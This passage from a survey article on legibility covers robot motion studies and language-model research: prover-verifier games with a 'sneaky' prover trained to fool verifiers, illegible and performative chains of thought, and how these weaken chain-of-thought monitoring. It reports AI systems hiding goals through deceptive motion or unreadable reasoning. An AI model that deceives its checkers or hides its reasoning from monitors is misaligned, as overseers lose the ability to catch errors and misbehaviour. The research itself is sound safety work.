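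The taxonomy also covers agents that hide their intentions. An agent that can work out which actions would reveal its goal can choose actions that leave as many goals as possible open. Scott's peasants stayed hard to read by moving away or trading unofficially. A robot could hide its goal using the same model of the observer that makes it legible, and Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics to deceptive motion. Legible motion is therefore a design choice, and a robot that can produce it may not do so.

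### When the observer suspects something else

In Dragan's model, the observer has a list of possible goals that includes the robot's real one. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) adds the hypothesis that the robot has malfunctioned or is doing something the observer has not thought of. This "unknown" model gives every behaviour the same small probability, so the observer considers it more likely after seeing the robot do something that all the known goals make very unlikely.

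Explicability then becomes the total probability of all the explanations except the unknown one. Legibility becomes the total probability of the explanations that include the robot's true goal. The second total is part of the first, so a plan that people cannot explain cannot be legible either. An explicable plan can still be illegible, however. If a robot takes a route that would suit fetching either coffee or mail, people can explain the route but cannot tell which one the robot is fetching.

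To test this, the researchers showed people an office robot and named coffee and mail as possible goals. They said there might be other tasks too, and drew a plant and a rubbish bin on the map. In one version the robot took a roundabout path that ruled out the mail, which would be strong evidence for coffee under the older definition. Of the 30 people who passed a comprehension check, 27 said the robot was going for neither coffee nor mail. With a more direct path, 28 of 31 correctly said coffee.

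The set-up encouraged the first group to look for another explanation, so the 27 should not be taken as a typical rate. But Dragan and Srinivasa had already seen similar doubts about extreme paths with only two objects in view. The unknown hypothesis explains why those doubts arise, whereas the trust region only keeps the robot from raising them. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that legibility and explicability "cannot be fully isolated" outside limited cases. Earlier work had separated them by assuming either that the observer considered only one model of the robot, or that the right model was always among those the observer considered.

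People who know that a robot is trying to signal to them may accept a detour because they take it as part of the message. The robot would then have to model what people think it is trying to tell them, which is much harder.

### What a robot should make legible

A person might need to know more about a robot than which object its hand is reaching for. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), by Sandy Huang, David Held, Pieter Abbeel and Dragan, deals with the objectives behind a robot's behaviour rather than single goals. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) also define legibility more broadly, as reducing the observer's uncertainty about which model the robot is using. A model here includes the robot's abilities and costs as well as its goal.

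An assistive robot arm has no goal of its own and must infer its user's goal from the joystick. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm that moves in a way that reveals its guess. If a tissue and a cup lie in roughly the same direction, an efficient movement leaves the user unsure whether the arm has understood, so the user keeps steering. A legible movement shows the guess early, so the user can stop steering if it is right, or correct it before the arm has gone far if it is wrong. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 using a real arm, users understood the robot's guess better and put in less effort than with ordinary assistance.

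In a corridor, it may be more useful for a robot to signal which side it will pass on than where it is going. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor two metres wide while a robot came the other way. The robot was obviously heading for the far end, so a robot that signalled its destination just drove straight. Robots that signalled a side and adapted to the walker opened up a comfortable gap 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before the closest approach. A robot that signalled its destination did so only 0.1 seconds before, slightly later than one that signalled nothing. People also rated the adaptive robots as more competent. But when asked how quickly they could tell where the robot was going, they gave similar answers for all the robots, perhaps because the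 destination was always obvious.

The adaptive robots also kept to the side the walker seemed to be leaving free, so it is hard to credit the signal alone. Another version, which chose a side at random and stuck to it, also opened a gap 1.2 seconds ahead. People walked more smoothly with it than with the robot that signalled nothing, but rated it no more competent. Clear signalling seems to have helped people get past, but their good opinion of the robot seems to have depended on its adapting to them.

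In a second study, 45 other people walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They no longer rated the robots differently, but they settled sooner on how to pass when the robot signalled a side. With one of the two signalling methods, they also walked significantly more smoothly than with no signal.

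## Legible outputs and reasoning in language models

People watching a robot want to know what it is about to do, but people reading a language model's answer more often want to know whether it is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. They cite Dragan's work as an earlier use of "legibility", but they call a solution legible if its reader could spot any error in it. This resembles Van Nostrand's epistemic legibility, except that the reader must be able to spot errors even when the writer is trying to deceive them.

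### The prover-verifier game

The method needs two models. A large one, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. The small model stands in for a person, who may one day have to check the work of a far more capable system. The prover is legible to the verifier when both of these conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** on every problem, the prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
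- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write, even one trained to deceive it.

Neither condition is much use alone, since a verifier could be sound by rejecting everything. No neural network will satisfy them perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that usually accepts its correct solutions and is hard to fool with a limited set of attacks.

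Training goes in rounds:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. They train a fresh verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. They train the prover against that verifier by reinforcement learning. One model plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do.
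3. They add the new solutions to the pool and start again.

The reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If the average is 2, the helpful prover gains 1.5 points for a correct solution that scores 3.5 and loses 1.5 for an incorrect one with the same score. The signs are reversed for the sneaky prover. Either prover loses 1 point for a solution that scores below average, correct or not.

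This last rule, surprisingly, puts persuasion ahead of correctness, but the opposite priority worked worse. With correctness first, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly came to differ in style, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of finding the mistakes.

The sneaky prover's errors became harder to see as training went on. One early solution that scored well was supposed to work out how many glasses of lemonade a seller had left, but rambled about whether the seller's relatives had applied pressure. A later one, about the cost of paint, set out every step properly but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so counted four gallons of paint when three were enough.

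### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues compared the game with rewarding a prover only for right answers. The prover trained the second way became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

The researchers tested what people could follow by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They paid the contractors for finishing and did not tell them whether their judgements were correct. The experiment produced 15,983 judgements. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance.

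The contractors could reliably judge solutions from the original model, before either kind of training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for correctness, especially on questions that model often got wrong, where checking matters most. They got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, and by the end they judged these about as well as the original model's.

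By then the helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model, but still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracy as 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

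Surprisingly, training against a small model helped people, even though nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. But the size of the verifier matters. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute gave similar results. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check the work at all, while a sneaky prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. If the pattern is real, developers would have to find a suitable verifier for each new model, much as robot designers have to find the right limit on exaggeration.

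The method also needs problems with known answers, where people have the least need for a checkable solution. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that legibility would carry over to problems nobody can grade, but they could not test this because they used a single set of easy and rather standardized problems. During training, a solution counted as correct if its final number was right, even if its steps were faulty.

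The paper's abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This result comes from an earlier pilot with only 10 people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, although practice would have improved their judgment. GPT-4's piece-by-piece grades of the solutions are better evidence that the flaws became subtler. The worst piece of each solution stayed obviously bad, but the rest became sounder.

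### A second model as translator

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the legibility tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out an answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model work in whatever way gave the best answers and training another to write up the result.

In their version of this, Kim and Lee first trained a "solver" for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. They trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier could check them, while keeping the final answers the same. They also trained a "sneaky" translator to argue for wrong answers, giving it the correct answer so that it could avoid that one.

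On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator 56.9 percent. A prover that Kim and Lee trained with a close variant of the original game was right 22.3 percent of the time. The comparison probably makes the translator look better than it should, because this prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused part of the accuracy gap.

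The translator's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because its reward depended on repeating the solver's answer. It did so 99.8 percent of the time, so its accuracy was bound to be close to the solver's. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translator's solutions easier to check. They report only that the text generally became shorter and better organized. Since the solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems, the translator also wrote up many wrong answers, which people would need to notice. A test like OpenAI's, with a time limit and a mixture of right and wrong solutions, would show whether they do.

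### Unreadable chains of thought

Another reason Kirchner and colleagues wanted a separate translator was that training a model's reasoning to suit a reader might encourage the model to hide its intentions. This matters because developers now look for signs of misbehaviour in the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. But if developers reward only the final answer, nothing in the reward keeps that reasoning readable.

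In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 models and found that some already produced illegible reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave the final answer in coherent prose. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more readable. Harder questions produced less legible reasoning, and so did larger models within the same family of training methods. When Jose cut the reasoning off at the point where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53 percent, which suggested that the illegible text helped the models reach correct answers.

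The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, doubted the results for R1. Companies that sell access to R1, an open model, run it on their own servers, and a badly configured server can make it lapse into strings of unrelated words in both its reasoning and its final answers. Nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with Jose's code, changing only the hosting company, from Targon to Novita. As before, R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text.

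Novita's R1 had an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original paper. None of its chains of thought scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported 29.4 percent above 7. It also got fewer answers wrong, 28.8 percent compared with 40.3 percent for Targon's R1. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, the error rate fell from 78 to 48 percent. Both companies seem to have used the same reduced numerical precision, so precision probably does not explain the difference. Most likely, Targon's copy of the model was not working properly.

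Jose accepted this, and wrote that the paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims". Jose also mentioned other feedback that the grader had given inflated scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. The evidence that models can use illegible reasoning still stands, and perhaps the results for QwQ do too. Jose thought those results depended less on the provider, but was not confident about this. The 53 percent figure also needs care, because it compares illegible reasoning with no further reasoning, and a readable version might have worked better still. As Jose pointed out, though, a model that can use text people cannot monitor is worrying even if readable text would work better.

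R1 was one of the main examples of illegible reasoning, but after the re-run, the gibberish attributed to it looks more like the result of a server fault than of its training. The re-run does not show that models always reason legibly. In nostalgebraist's experience, OpenAI's o3 soon drifts into very strange language on the same kind of science question.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, provides similar evidence. It gave R1's reasoning 99.2 percent for legibility, and no chain from any of the five models it tested scored below the middle of the scale. The study included only questions that the models had answered correctly, which would have excluded most of Jose's worst examples, because about 70 percent of those ended in wrong answers. It would still have included the others, so the absence of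 low scores suggests that R1's reasoning is readable when the model is running properly.

### Legible to a weaker model

Readable text may still leave out steps that the reader needs, so Emmons and colleagues separately score "coverage", which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Suppose someone asks in English for the length of the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A model that writes only that it must compute the square root of 25 gets full marks for legibility but half marks for coverage. A complete derivation in German gets full marks for coverage but none for legibility, because Emmons and colleagues assume that the person asking should be able to read the reply unaided.

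Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether a weaker model could use a stronger model's reasoning. They gave the weak model the first few percent of the strong model's chain of thought and asked it to finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer portions. A chain scores well if the weak model's average accuracy across all the portions is high. They tested 84,396 chains from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The weak models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and a small version of Meta's Llama.

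The more accurate strong models tended to be less useful to the weak ones (a correlation of −0.39). Controlling for reasoning length hardly changed the correlation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, at 81 percent, but came eleventh for usefulness. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B came second for usefulness with 58 percent accuracy.

This looks like another legibility tax, but the pattern is weak. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the three most accurate models and also the most useful, and R1 came third for usefulness with almost the same accuracy. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and overall usefulness is only about −0.17. Nobody had trained these models to be useful to weaker ones, so the study cannot show how much such training would reduce accuracy.

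The score is related to how well weak models can check reasoning, at least in mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge whether chains of thought were correct. In mathematics, the weak models wrongly reported errors less often for models with more useful reasoning. On the science questions, this link disappeared after the researchers controlled for length, probably because a weak model can redo arithmetic but cannot check a chemistry fact it never learned.

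Roytburg and colleagues note that earlier work "defines legibility inconsistently", and their own measure adds to the variety:

| Study | Reader | What counts as legible |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | A small verifier, and contractors with 45 seconds | The reader accepts correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones |
| Jose | GPT-4o | The text is free of meaningless passages |
| Emmons and colleagues | An AI judge standing in for the user | The user could follow the text in the language of the question |
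| Roytburg and colleagues | Small language models | The reader can finish the problem from part of the text |

These measures can disagree about the same text. Longer reasoning tended to be more useful to the weak models, even though much of it was repetitive. OpenReasoning-32B wrote about eight times as much as the tersest model. A person with 45 seconds would probably prefer the terse one, but Roytburg and colleagues ran no tests with people. Claiming that some kind of training makes a model "more legible" means little unless researchers say who has to read the text and for what purpose. MacIver made the same point about the word in general.

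### Readable text and the reasoning behind it

None of these measures shows whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it does. (Kim and Lee instead call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer.) Faithfulness hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because a reader can check the steps however the author found them. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately left it out of their definition. But it is very important when looking for bad intentions, since a clear and sensible text could omit them. Kulveit had the same worry about the reasons people give for their intuitions.

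Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this gap by comparing models' text with their internal activity. At each reasoning step, they used this activity to estimate how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the internal estimate and the text matched on 61.9 percent of steps. In 58.0 percent of the mismatches, the estimate had mostly stopped changing while deliberation continued in the text.

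Their method counts a model as committed once the correct answer passes a probability of 30 percent, so some models may not yet have ruled out other answers. But when the researchers replaced the text of steps where the estimate had settled, the final accuracy barely changed, which suggests that much of this text did not contribute to the answer. The text need not be deceptive, since a person who guesses an answer and then writes out the working does something similar. But a reader cannot tell from fluent reasoning when or how the model arrived at its answer.

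Emmons and colleagues try to limit the problem by using only difficult tasks. On an easy question, the text may be a justification added afterwards, but on a hard enough one the model has to write out its steps to succeed, and a monitor can read them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which weakens this safeguard.
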